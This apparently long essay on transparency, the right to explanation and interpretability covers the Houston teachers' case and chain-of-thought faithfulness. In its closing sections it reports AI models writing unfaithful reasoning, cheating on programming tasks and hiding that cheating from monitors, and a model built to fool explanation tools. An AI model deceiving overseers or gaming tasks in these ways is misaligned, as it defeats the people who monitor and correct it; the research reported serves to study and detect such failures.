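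Taylor also warns that the right would require far closer scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers, and an overhaul of banking, medicine and policing. She thinks the case for the right must be strong enough to justify this burden, but does not treat the burden as a refutation. Her alternative is to judge automated decisions by their results. If they consistently favour the rich, people have sufficient grounds to object without knowing why. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists feel. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well judging outcomes can protect individual autonomy. Vaassen's imaginary hiring system suggests that it sometimes cannot, since the student was unable to plan a career even though every outcome was right.

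Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, distinguish several rights that people often conflate. One is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Another rests on public reason, Rawls's standard for justifying state power to citizens. A third is a right to a general account of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at giving people what they want from it. They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. Central banks, for instance, set interest rates using models that few borrowers could understand.

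Their claim about better alternatives is persuasive in many cases. The Arkansas woman who lost a job because a company confused her with someone else needed to see her file and have it corrected, and an explanation of the matching algorithm would have added little.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. That rarity is a doubtful reason to deny one. Few prisoners in a well-run country are held unlawfully, yet every prisoner may ask a court to review the detention, because nobody knows in advance which detentions are unlawful. The case for such a protection depends on the burden of offering it to everyone, which is manageable for court review. But if explaining every decision meant giving up a much more accurate model, the loss of accuracy might do more harm than the rare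 errors that explanations would catch.

Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring explanations often does make decisions worse. They oppose the claim that people's interest in informed self-advocacy gives them a general right to explanation. For self-advocacy, they say, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone can check it independently. This is manageable when the criteria exist in advance, as with a minimum age for a pension. In other decisions, the decision-maker has to discover what matters. Suppose a laboratory choosing its next director must give each rejected candidate reasons that she can check. The committee will tend to favour things that anyone can count, such as publications and years of experience, over judgements that might have led to a better choice. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and a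 structurally similar one in AI systems. Requiring detailed explanations everywhere would therefore make decisions systematically worse, and self-advocacy alone cannot justify that.

They accept that people are sometimes entitled to a detailed explanation, but they ground that entitlement in legality, fairness and trust. A court, for example, must be able to show that it applied the law, so Josef K. still has a valid complaint. Employment is a harder case for Vredenburgh, because many of her examples concern jobs, and employers often have to discover what makes a good employee. She can reply that she asks only for the general rule and its rationale, which is much less than a full account of each decision. This reply narrows the disagreement, but a firm that is still discovering its criteria may have no settled rule to publish.

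### How a more accurate program can lead to worse decisions

London, Durán and Jongsma, and Krishnan mostly judge AI by its results. By the same standard, Buijsman argues that accuracy is not enough, because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and the result also depends on how well that person uses the program. In one experiment he cites, people with help from a program that was 86 per cent accurate did slightly worse than people without help. Hatherley and colleagues made the same point about medicine in 2022, arguing that a less accurate program could be better for patients if doctors understood it.

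In a hypothetical case, a hospital is choosing between two programs that check scans for cancer. One is more accurate but does not show the doctor its reasons, so she rejects a tenth of its correct answers and notices only a fifth of its mistakes. The other is less accurate but shows its reasons, and she uses it better.

| Out of 1,000 scans | Opaque program | Readable program |
|---|---|---|
| Program is right | 900 | 850 |
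| Doctor accepts the right answer | 810 (90%) | 816 (96%) |
| Program is wrong | 100 | 150 |
| Doctor corrects the mistake | 20 (20%) | 60 (40%) |
| Final decision is right | 830 | 876 |

The hospital gets 46 more decisions right with the less accurate program. In general, if A is the share of cases the program gets right, K the share of its right answers that the doctor keeps, and C the share of its mistakes that she corrects, the share of correct final decisions is:

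A × K + (1 − A) × C

By this formula, if the doctor used both programs equally well, the more accurate one would lead to better decisions, provided that the share of right answers she accepted was larger than the share of mistakes she corrected. The opaque program would lead to worse decisions only if she used it enough less well to cancel its advantage of 50 scans. If she still corrected a fifth of its mistakes, she would need to accept just over 95 per cent of its right answers to do as well as she would with the other program.

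The harm in this example comes from the doctor rejecting 90 of the opaque program's correct answers. If she accepted everything it told her, she would get 900 scans right, more than with the readable program. With blind trust, the opaque program would be the worse choice only if doctors using the readable one got more than 900 right. The count also weights all errors equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

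A sceptic could therefore suggest removing the doctor. Buijsman points out that human oversight is a common requirement for high-risk systems, including under the European Union's AI Act, but a legal requirement does not show that oversight improves decisions. He also accepts that if an opaque system still gives better results overall, despite the way people use it, its results give no reason to object to it. London has a partial defence, because the trials he asked for would measure patients' health and would detect the hospital's problem. Buijsman's criticism applies fully only to people who judge a program by its accuracy alone.

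The example also assumes that showing doctors the reasons helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Buijsman concedes that the evidence for this is limited and that the usual methods of explanation have helped little so far. His second argument concerns what happens after the decision. A patient or borrower may accept all the facts and still think the reasoning was bad, but she cannot argue against reasoning that nobody can state. If successful challenges lead an institution to correct its mistakes, an explainable process may become more accurate after a few years than one that started out ahead. This is plausible, but it depends on people making the challenges and on someone acting on them.

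### Explaining the decision instead of the program

Buijsman would let opaque AI help with important decisions, but he proposes that a person be able to explain the final decision without referring to the program. He thinks the worst arrangement is one where the program proposes the decision and a person merely checks it.

One of his examples is a program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, but doesn't tell doctors whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors make the diagnosis from test results they understand, so they can explain it in the ordinary way. Breast screening normally takes two radiologists. In a Swedish study, one radiologist and one AI system examined each woman's scan independently, and she went on to further tests if either found something suspicious. This arrangement found more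 cancers with less work.

Buijsman's third example comes from health insurance. A program pays any claim that it scores highly enough, and the company checks a sample of these payments. An employee assesses all other claims without help from AI. The program can approve claims but not reject them, so anyone whose claim fails can speak to a person who knows why.

The insurance arrangement could work for Turunen's bank. A model could approve the easy loans, and an officer could decide the rest and explain each refusal. Some opacity would remain, because nobody could say why the model gave some applicants money at once and made others wait. An officer who knows that the model declined to approve an application might also view it with suspicion, although the insurer in Buijsman's example tries to prevent this by describing the claims its model does not approve as complicated ones that need human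 attention.

Doctors using the sepsis program can explain a diagnosis by the tests they ran, but if the program never suggested a test that would have shown something else, their explanation will be sincere but incomplete. Buijsman assumes that clinicians will keep the skill to judge which tests a patient needs. The proposal also requires a separate human decision to explain, so it is a poor fit for an AI agent that carries out a whole task alone.

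### Where reliability is enough

London's argument succeeds where people can check whether the system was right, where the person affected wants the same result as the people using it, and where she does not need to know the criteria to plan her life. Recognising a cancerous mole meets these conditions, because a biopsy can show whether the system was right. Refusing a loan does not meet them, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so even its own measure of accuracy leaves them out.

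The powerful general models that worry Amodei meet the conditions least well. Trials can establish that a drug is safe because thousands of patients take it under observation and its harms are common enough to count. Nobody can run enough trials of a model to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. A developer that promised reliability instead of understanding might be unable to show that such a model is reliable.

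Even where reliability is enough, the developer still has to disclose evidence of it. A hospital cannot follow London's advice unless it knows which task the developer tested, whose data it used, what alternative it compared the system with, and how the system failed. Krishnan's method also requires someone to disclose the outcomes. Neither position supports a company that refuses to explain its model and also keeps its test results private.

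## The view that transparency alone leaves people without agency

If Turunen's bank gave him its rule, the justification for it, its test results and a faithful explanation of his refusal, he would know exactly why he had no car loan, but he might not be able to do anything about it. If every other lender used the same model, applying elsewhere would not help. If he found a mistake, he would still need someone at the bank with the authority to correct it. He would also have had no say in the rule.

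Some critics conclude that transparency gives people much less than its supporters promise. Human agency depends on at least four conditions:

1. People know how a decision affects them and what it is based on.
2. They have acceptable alternatives, such as another lender or a human assessor.
3. They can contest the decision before someone who is able to change it.
4. They have a say in the rules, directly or through representatives.

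Disclosure supplies only the first of these, and only to people who can use the information. It can reveal an existing alternative, as when Apple and Goldman Sachs told rejected applicants how to win approval, but it can't create one. Vredenburgh's idea of informed self-advocacy covers much of this list, but she focuses mainly on the knowledge it requires, while these critics focus on the rest.

### Seeing a system without being able to change it

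Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, trace calls for transparency to an old assumption that anyone who can see how something works can also govern it. They describe ten ways this assumption fails. In one of their examples, Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and engineers with complete access to the software could not say exactly where the fault was. An organisation can also hide a damaging fact by releasing hundreds of reams of paper. Even a full release of code and data describes a system at only one moment, and the system may have changed by the time anyone has studied it.

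Their most important point about agency is that exposure often works through shame, so it has little effect on organisations that can ignore it. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have survived years of bad publicity. Meanwhile, individuals have to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters, and may then discover that they have no power to act on it.

Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people, institutions and rules around the software, instead of only inside it. This is good advice, but following it also requires disclosure, for example of who authorised the system, as Lazar demanded. The argument therefore counts against publishing code and expecting accountability to follow, but not against openness about how an institution uses its power.

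Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, develop the point about individual burdens by comparing explanation with consent. Websites ask people to accept privacy policies that hardly anyone reads and nobody can negotiate. Consent was supposed to give people control over their data, but in practice it mostly legitimizes companies' taking it. Edwards and Veale fear that a right to explanation will create a similar "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use explanations. They think this could be worse than the problem with consent, since even someone with all three may get little use from an explanation of a complex model.

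They add that data protection law gives rights to individuals, whereas algorithms usually cause harm by how they classify groups. A woman who learns that a bank refused her because of her short loan history cannot tell from this that the same rule excludes most women who apply.

The comparison with consent is limited, however, because a right that few people exercise can still protect many, provided that a successful challenge changes the system as well as the challenger's own case. If one borrower uses an explanation to find a fault in a bank's model and the bank repairs it, later applicants benefit too, whereas someone who ticks a consent box without reading gains nothing from the consent of more careful users.

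A person may also understand a decision perfectly and see that nobody gave her case proper thought. Arroyo could have received a complete and faithful account of how CrimSAFE screened her son, including that it ignored his present condition, and that account would have described a wrong. Behrends and colleagues propose duties of consideration to cover such cases. Some concern evidence, including whether the decision is accurate and whether the decision-maker ignored available evidence or used evidence that is morally off limits. Others concern what the decision-maker does with the evidence, including how it takes account of the person it is deciding about as an agent.

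An explanation can show that a landlord or a bank has failed in these duties, but it doesn't fulfil them. Behrends and colleagues still use the duties to defend transparency, because they think such failures weigh heavily against using opaque systems. This seems right, since a landlord who cannot find out what a program ignored cannot make up for it.

### Disclosure that does not communicate

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that transparency can make people less honest. Head teachers who know that their references will become public, for example, may write bland ones that are useless to employers. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen quotes her warning that "evasive and uninformative statements may substitute for truth-telling". A decade later, in *Trustworthiness Before Trust*, O'Neill contrasted systems of transparency, which can be ineffective or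 even counterproductive, with communication that people can easily assess. Disclosure requires only that someone release information, while communication also requires an audience that can follow the information and judge whether to believe it. If a bank posted a 300-page technical report on its website, it would disclose a great deal, but its borrowers would learn almost nothing from it.

Nguyen thinks experts often have good reasons that outsiders cannot follow. If they must justify everything to the public, they may start to act only on reasons the public will understand. They would then lose much of the value of their expertise, which he considers worse than evasion. His main example is Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities. For years it rated them chiefly on how much of each donation reached the people it was meant for. This looked sensible to donors, including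 Nguyen, but it pushed charities to cut spending on staff and equipment until some worked less well.

The same pressure can affect people who share an experience instead of a profession. Nguyen describes a university support group for LGBTQ+ students that had to justify its budget to administrators, most of whom did not belong to the group and did not see why its members needed a safe space.

Cordasco and Véliz made a similar argument about the laboratory choosing its director. Both arguments apply to the people who build and use models, though not directly to a finished model, which makes the same calculation whether or not anyone publishes it. A developer that has to publish a few safety scores, for example, may work on those scores and neglect dangers that are harder to measure. Nguyen says transparency is still worth using when the stakes are high and corruption is likely, because the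 intuitive judgements it discourages allow bias and corruption to thrive as well as expertise.

### The Houston teachers' case

In 2011 the Houston school district began using a value-added model to rate its teachers, much as Washington had done. The software company SAS owned the model, called EVAAS, and calculated the scores. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how it worked. It compared the growth in pupils' test scores with the average growth across the state, then divided the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

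teacher's index = value-added score ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. Suppose a teacher had a value-added score of −3. With a standard error of 1.6, her index, which is the score divided by the standard error, would be about −1.9 and she would get the second-lowest rating. With a standard error of 1.4, it would be about −2.1 and she would get the lowest. The district admitted that teachers could not calculate the score or the standard error for themselves.

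In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014, only between a fifth and a quarter of those teachers left. The teachers' union identified twelve members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All of them resigned, retired or accepted another post before any formal dismissal hearing.

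The district gave teachers a general description of the method, instructions for reading their reports, and a list of the pupils whose results counted towards their scores, but did not let them see the code or most of the data. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to do so. Because the model compared teachers with one another, an error in one score could affect the rest, so a teacher could be sure of her own score only if she could check them all. The union's expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would have, but he could not reproduce the scores either.

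Texas law already entitled a teacher facing dismissal to a hearing, where she could bring a representative, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The Houston teachers' position was the opposite of the fully informed Turunen's. They had a procedure for contesting the decision but did not know enough to use it.

The union and a group of teachers sued in 2014. Their main claim relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee that the state will give people a fair hearing before it takes away their liberty or property, which can include a secure job. In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss this claim. He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They could question the laboratory's director but could not have their urine samples retested, because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had found this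 unfair, and Smith held that teachers were similarly entitled to test the accuracy of their scores.

The ruling let the claim go forward and was not a final judgment. Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims. He rejected their argument that the model was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them, holding that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". He also rejected their argument that it was too vague to show them how to get better ratings, because he thought it enough that they knew how the system worked in general and that they could lose their jobs over a low score. By "accuracy" he meant only that SAS had followed its own method correctly with the right data. The teachers therefore had a strong claim to be able to check the calculation for errors, but no constitutional claim to a good measure of teaching or to advice they could plan around.

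Smith did not think SAS had to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body makes such important decisions with a secret algorithm that teachers cannot check, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, "leaving the trade secrets intact".

The two sides settled in October 2017. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, an announcement by the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to discuss teacher appraisal, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so the lawsuit may not be the only reason it stopped using the scores. But the district had told the court that it was considering value-added models again, including SAS's, and the settlement limited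 how it could use them. Education Week (2017) counted the case among more than a dozen that teachers' unions had brought nationwide at about the same time.

### Whether transparency is unnecessary or harmful

Few defenders of transparency think it is enough. Vredenburgh says an explanation achieves little without an appeals process, and *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls for both explanations and accessible ways to challenge errors and obtain redress. The critics' argument is therefore most useful against laws and company policies that offer people only information.

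Ananny and Crawford go further and say that looking inside a system is sometimes unnecessary. Houston partly supports them, since the settlement protected teachers who never learned how SAS had calculated their scores. But the union needed other information to get that far. During the lawsuit the district had to answer questions and hand over documents, and it admitted that mistakes could occur, that it did not audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. These admissions were central to the ruling. Texas law guaranteed teachers hearings, but these were of little use because teachers could not check the main evidence against them. The case is good evidence that people can protect themselves without seeing the code, but it doesn't show that they can do so without transparency.

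The Houston case also supports the best reply to the transparency fallacy: individuals do not have to use the information themselves. Unions, courts, journalists and researchers can study a system on behalf of people who lack the time and training. The Houston union had more than 6,100 members, and could sustain a lawsuit for three years and call on an expert. When even the expert could not reproduce the scores, this became evidence that no teacher could. Transparency in this case helped people act together, which is as much a part of human agency as acting alone.

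Edwards and Veale would accept much of this reply. They want regulators and campaigning organisations to have the power to review a whole system for accuracy and bias, instead of only challenging decisions one by one. In a later paper, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they still give individual rights "a firm place in the toolbox", but ask for more attention to judicial review, impact assessments and agencies that act for users. So they mainly object to leaving the work to individuals. *Transparent to whom* likewise concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience for the information.

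Such an audience does not always exist. People who are refused loans rarely know one another, and they have no union. The constitutional claim in Houston was also possible only because the employer was a public body, so a private company's staff could not have made it.

The law strongly affects what organised groups can find out. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Ng's view that due process has produced the highest level of disclosure about automated systems in the United States. Britain has freedom of information and data protection laws, but AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025) reports an argument by another contributor, Sinclair, that they have not prevented widespread unlawful automation. Sinclair blames ineffective information laws, a lack of successful challenges under data protection law, and weak enforcement by the regulator.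 Collective action is also slow. The twelve Houston teachers had lost their posts by 2014, and the suit sought to end the policy, not to compensate anyone.

The more serious charge is that transparency harms people by making them responsible for protecting themselves. A bank that has published its criteria can tell a refused borrower that he should have read them, just as a website can point to its terms and conditions. Wang makes a related argument, which Klenk discussed in 2023, that disclosing how an algorithm works can make behaviour that benefits its operator seem normal, and that this can amount to manipulation when the operator is much more powerful than the people affected. For example, if a lender announces that it rewards people for holding several credit cards, customers may take out more cards and stop asking whether the rule is reasonable.

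These harms are real, but secrecy would not prevent them. A borrower who does not know the criteria still suffers for failing to meet them, and has less chance of showing that they are unfair. Secrecy also favors people with enough money, who, as Edwards and Veale point out, can work out a hidden model by sending it many queries and studying the answers. The harm comes chiefly from treating disclosure as the institution's only obligation to the borrower. A law could require the bank to publish its criteria and still hold it responsible for unfair ones.

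Transparency can also do harm by exposing the wrong people. Ananny and Crawford note that it can let the authorities intimidate vulnerable groups. In Houston, the scores showed the school board each teacher's supposed effectiveness, while the method behind them was kept secret from the teachers. The teachers also alleged that the district made supervisors align their ratings of classroom teaching with the scores. The district denied this, and Smith found that the evidence left the question open. If it happened, it was the kind of damage Nguyen describes, because an easily reported number replaced the judgement of people who had watched the lessons.

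### What has to accompany transparency

Courts can show what an effective right to contest a decision would require, because they have long experience of hearing both sides. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes several systems that already assist courts. Sweden uses a program called OxRec to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and a Dutch pilot uses a language model to help judges write verdicts in criminal cases. The right to explanation in the European Union's data protection law does not apply to tools like these, because it covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does cover such tools and entitles people to a meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

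The EU's highest court has said that the main purpose of the data protection right is to let people contest decisions, and Metikoš and van Domselaar read the AI Act's right the same way. But neither law states why contestation matters, and they argue that the reason affects what an explanation must contain. Contestation may be valuable because it corrects errors. It may also show respect for litigants, either as rational agents or as people in a relationship with the court, even when it does not change the verdict.

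To correct errors, a litigant needs to know how the system handled her own case. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case but can describe only in general terms how it does so. INACIA, a Brazilian system that sorts cases by their legal merits, gives specific reasons for each classification. Specific reasons are easier to argue with, but if they don't reflect how the system classified the case, a litigant could spend her hearing refuting an argument that had no effect on the result. A plausible but unfaithful explanation might make her feel respected for a while, but it would be a poor way to respect her.

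Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that the relationship-based approach may protect contestation best, because it focuses on whether the right works in practice. They also note that, apart from a right to lodge a complaint, the AI Act gives people no procedural rights for using their explanations.

An appeal works only if the person who hears it can disagree with the system. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that human control requires understanding how a system decides, as well as the power to set its goals and to reject or change its outputs. A doctor who disputes a program's diagnosis, for example, must be able to make a correction that takes effect. Formal authority to override a system is not enough if officials consistently defer to it, as AUSPUBLAW's book forum points out. But a judge could have complete control over her software and still refuse to listen to the defendant,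 so a professional's control over a system does not by itself give any control to the person affected by the decision.

A successful appeal must also lead to a remedy. The Houston district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay to reanalyze the whole district and the result might change everyone else's rating. Even a teacher who proved that her score was wrong would therefore have had no prompt way to get it corrected. An employer that cannot afford to correct its scores should not dismiss people because of them.

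The option to refuse is harder to provide. Edwards and Veale suggest making more use of two existing European rights, which in some circumstances let people have their data erased or move it to another service. These may help someone leave a social network, but a borrower who erases his data still needs a loan. Refusing helps him only if a person will assess his application without much extra delay or cost. A defendant cannot refuse to be judged, so a fair appeal matters more to him.

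Participation in design, which is close to what *Magnifica Humanitas* calls for, can help people who would never bring an appeal, because it changes the rule before anyone applies it. Participants need not be programmers. Teachers could have told the Houston school district which pupils were hard to compare, or that it should not dismiss anyone over a score it could not recalculate. But an institution can also consult people and then ignore their advice. The panel that the Houston settlement created could only discuss and recommend.

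A legal duty to consult people gives them more agency than transparency alone. In August 2023 the Houston union sued again, this time over a new evaluation system introduced by the district's state-appointed superintendent. Texas AFT's *Changes in the works for state's teacher evaluation system* reports the union's claim that the district had broken state law by failing to gather input from teachers. The union also complained that the criteria were still unclear, according to Community Impact's *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system* (2023). A judge temporarily blocked the new system the day after the union sued, without deciding whether the claim was correct. The district's board then adopted the state's standard appraisal system for that school year, and the union dropped the case, as FOX 26 Houston's *Houston teachers' union dismiss lawsuit against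 HISD superintendent* reports. Because the teachers claimed a legal right to help shape the rules, they could object before the district used them, without having to show that anyone had miscalculated a score.

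## Whether what engineers can see is what others are owed

Engineers' understanding of a model helps other people only if it is correct and reaches them in a form they can use. In the Houston case, SAS presumably understood its own software, yet the teachers still could not check a single score. That is a reason to doubt an assumption often made by people who defend interpretability research, that once engineers understand their models, the public will be able to hold companies to account for them.

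### One refusal explained in four ways

Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula:

score = 50 + income − (2 × debt) − (10 × missed payments) + (2 × years at current address)

The bank measures income and debt in thousands of euros, counts payments missed in the past twelve months, and lends to anyone who scores at least 70. Leena earns €40,000 and owes €12,000. She has just missed a payment, and she moved house a year ago. Her score is 50 + 40 − 24 − 10 + 2 = 58, so the bank refuses her.

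The bank could show Leena the weights, which are the numbers in the formula. Engineers use these to check that the program does what the bank intended. If someone had typed +10 instead of −10 for missed payments, the mistake would be obvious. Because there are only four inputs, Leena can also use the weights to recalculate her score and try out any change she likes, which she could not do with four thousand inputs.

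It could also give her an attribution, which divides the result among the inputs. This requires a comparison, because an income of €40,000 helps or hurts her only relative to someone else's. The table compares her with two groups.

| Input | Leena | Average applicant | Points gained or lost | Average applicant under 30 | Points gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 | €38,000 | +2 | €30,000 | +10 |
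| Debt | €12,000 | €8,000 | −8 | €10,000 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Years at address | 1 | 6 | −10 | 2 | −2 |
| Score | 58 | 79 | −21 | 59 | −1 |

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, can give different correct answers depending on the comparison group. Leena's recent move counts most against her when she is compared with all applicants, but her missed payment counts most when she is compared with applicants under 30. A bank that preferred not to discuss addresses could choose the younger group and cite the missed payment.

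A counterfactual explanation tells Leena what would have changed the result. She needs 12 more points, and she would have had them with €6,000 less debt. She could also wait a year. She would then gain 10 points because the missed payment will no longer count, and 2 for another year at her address, which would bring her to exactly the 70 she needs if nothing else changes. A bank that mentioned only the debt would be telling the truth, but Leena might empty her savings to pay it down when she could have waited.

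Finally, the bank could state its rule and justify it. It might say that about one in twenty past borrowers with scores near 70 failed to repay, and that it will not accept a higher rate. It counts debt because debt reduces what people can afford, and time at an address because people who had recently moved repaid less often. Leena could reply that she moved to take a better job.

To find out why the program was refusing too many people, an engineer would study the model's weights and the attributions for many applicants. Leena needs the counterfactual if she plans to apply again, the attribution if she suspects an error in her file, and the justification if she thinks the rule is unfair. Studying the model could not supply the justification, because managers chose the threshold of 70 when they decided how many bad loans to accept.

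### Methods for models that nobody can read

When a model is too complicated to read, someone has to estimate what Leena's bank could look up. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP change the inputs many times and record how the output changes. They need only query access to the model, so outside auditors can use them as well as engineers. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some give the same explanation even after researchers alter the model's parameters.

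For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the result. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives an example in which the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute" on the same picture. The map shows a doctor or an engineer which parts of the picture affected the result, but not how the model interpreted them.

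By 2020 researchers also knew that a dishonest company could exploit these methods. Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that used race to make decisions about real people, but detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate and used something harmless to decide those. The resulting explanations largely hid its use of race. Researchers have since turned towards methods that examine a model's internals. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, counts eleven papers on explainability in 2026, up from two in 2025, and credits these methods for the increase. These are small numbers from a single workshop, but the large laboratories have also published a lot of this work.

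Counterfactuals are easier to verify. If Leena's bank used an opaque model and told her that €6,000 less debt would have been enough, anyone allowed to run the model again could check this, though they would not learn whether the model treated debt sensibly.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, looks for features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) and circuits (the routes by which features affect one another). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic offered to customers at the time. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and its active features suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model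 answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the state as an intermediate step.

Only specialists can use findings about a model's internal circuits. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind one answer, even when the prompt was a few dozen words long. Researchers also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders have for Claude only if Anthropic grants it.

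A newer method describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Claude model to put the numbers inside the original into words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from those words alone. A good reconstruction suggests that the description captured something real. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English prompts with replies still in other languages.

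The discovery answered an engineer's question by showing Anthropic which data to repair. A user who received a reply in Russian would mainly want one in English. Still, more people can read these descriptions than can read a circuit diagram. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) admits that the company's earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". But some of the new descriptions contain false details. For instance, a description may refer to a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty.

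### Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is the only kind of explanation here that anyone can read without tools or training, so its accuracy is especially important. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should treat it as an explanation without further checks. They require each step to matter to the answer, the answer to depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning to disclose every important cause. They also require the reasoning to be sound, which is odd because a faithful report of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning, as they partly concede.

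Most tests of faithfulness introduce a known influence on a model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions that influence. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic inserted hints that stated an answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. A separate study found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which its developer had not trained to reason at length.

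Researchers who look inside a model can sometimes see what its explanations leave out. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, it wrote out calculations that ended in 4. Its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and invented a figure that would lead there. When the same model added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate with a kind of memorised table, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits, as schoolchildren learn to do.

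These failures also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. It finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

The percentages do not measure how often a model's reasoning is false in general. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and a model may leave out a hint and still report the rest of its reasoning correctly. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. On a hard task, a model may need to write out intermediate steps to reach the answer, and those steps are then part of the computation. Researchers at OpenAI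 caught models cheating on programming tasks by reading the plans the models had written down. But when the researchers penalised such plans during training, the models learned to cheat without writing them down.

The tested models are also old by late 2026. Newer evidence from the laboratories concerns whether written reasoning reveals misbehaviour, not whether it is complete. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, so better models do not necessarily produce more revealing explanations.

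People rely on written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 research papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and found that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did so, and in law and finance, 3 of 13. The groups are small and the papers describe research, so this is weak evidence about what hospitals and banks do, but it does show that many specialists accept explanations they have not tested.

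Barez and colleagues answer the objection that people rationalise too by arguing that developers may inspect a model's internals in ways nobody may inspect a person's mind. This is a good reason to ask more of developers, but it is less useful to a bank's customer, who can inspect neither the model nor a person's mind.

### How much of a model researchers can account for

No laboratory has published a figure for the share of a leading model's behaviour it can explain, and the available figures measure other things. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on a small model, and added that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They studied a more readable substitute with 30 million features instead of the model itself, and the substitute reproduced the original only approximately.

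The descriptions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a model's internal activity, measured one layer at a time. A description can allow a good reconstruction while getting details wrong. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identified causes. When Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse and used the edited description to alter the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

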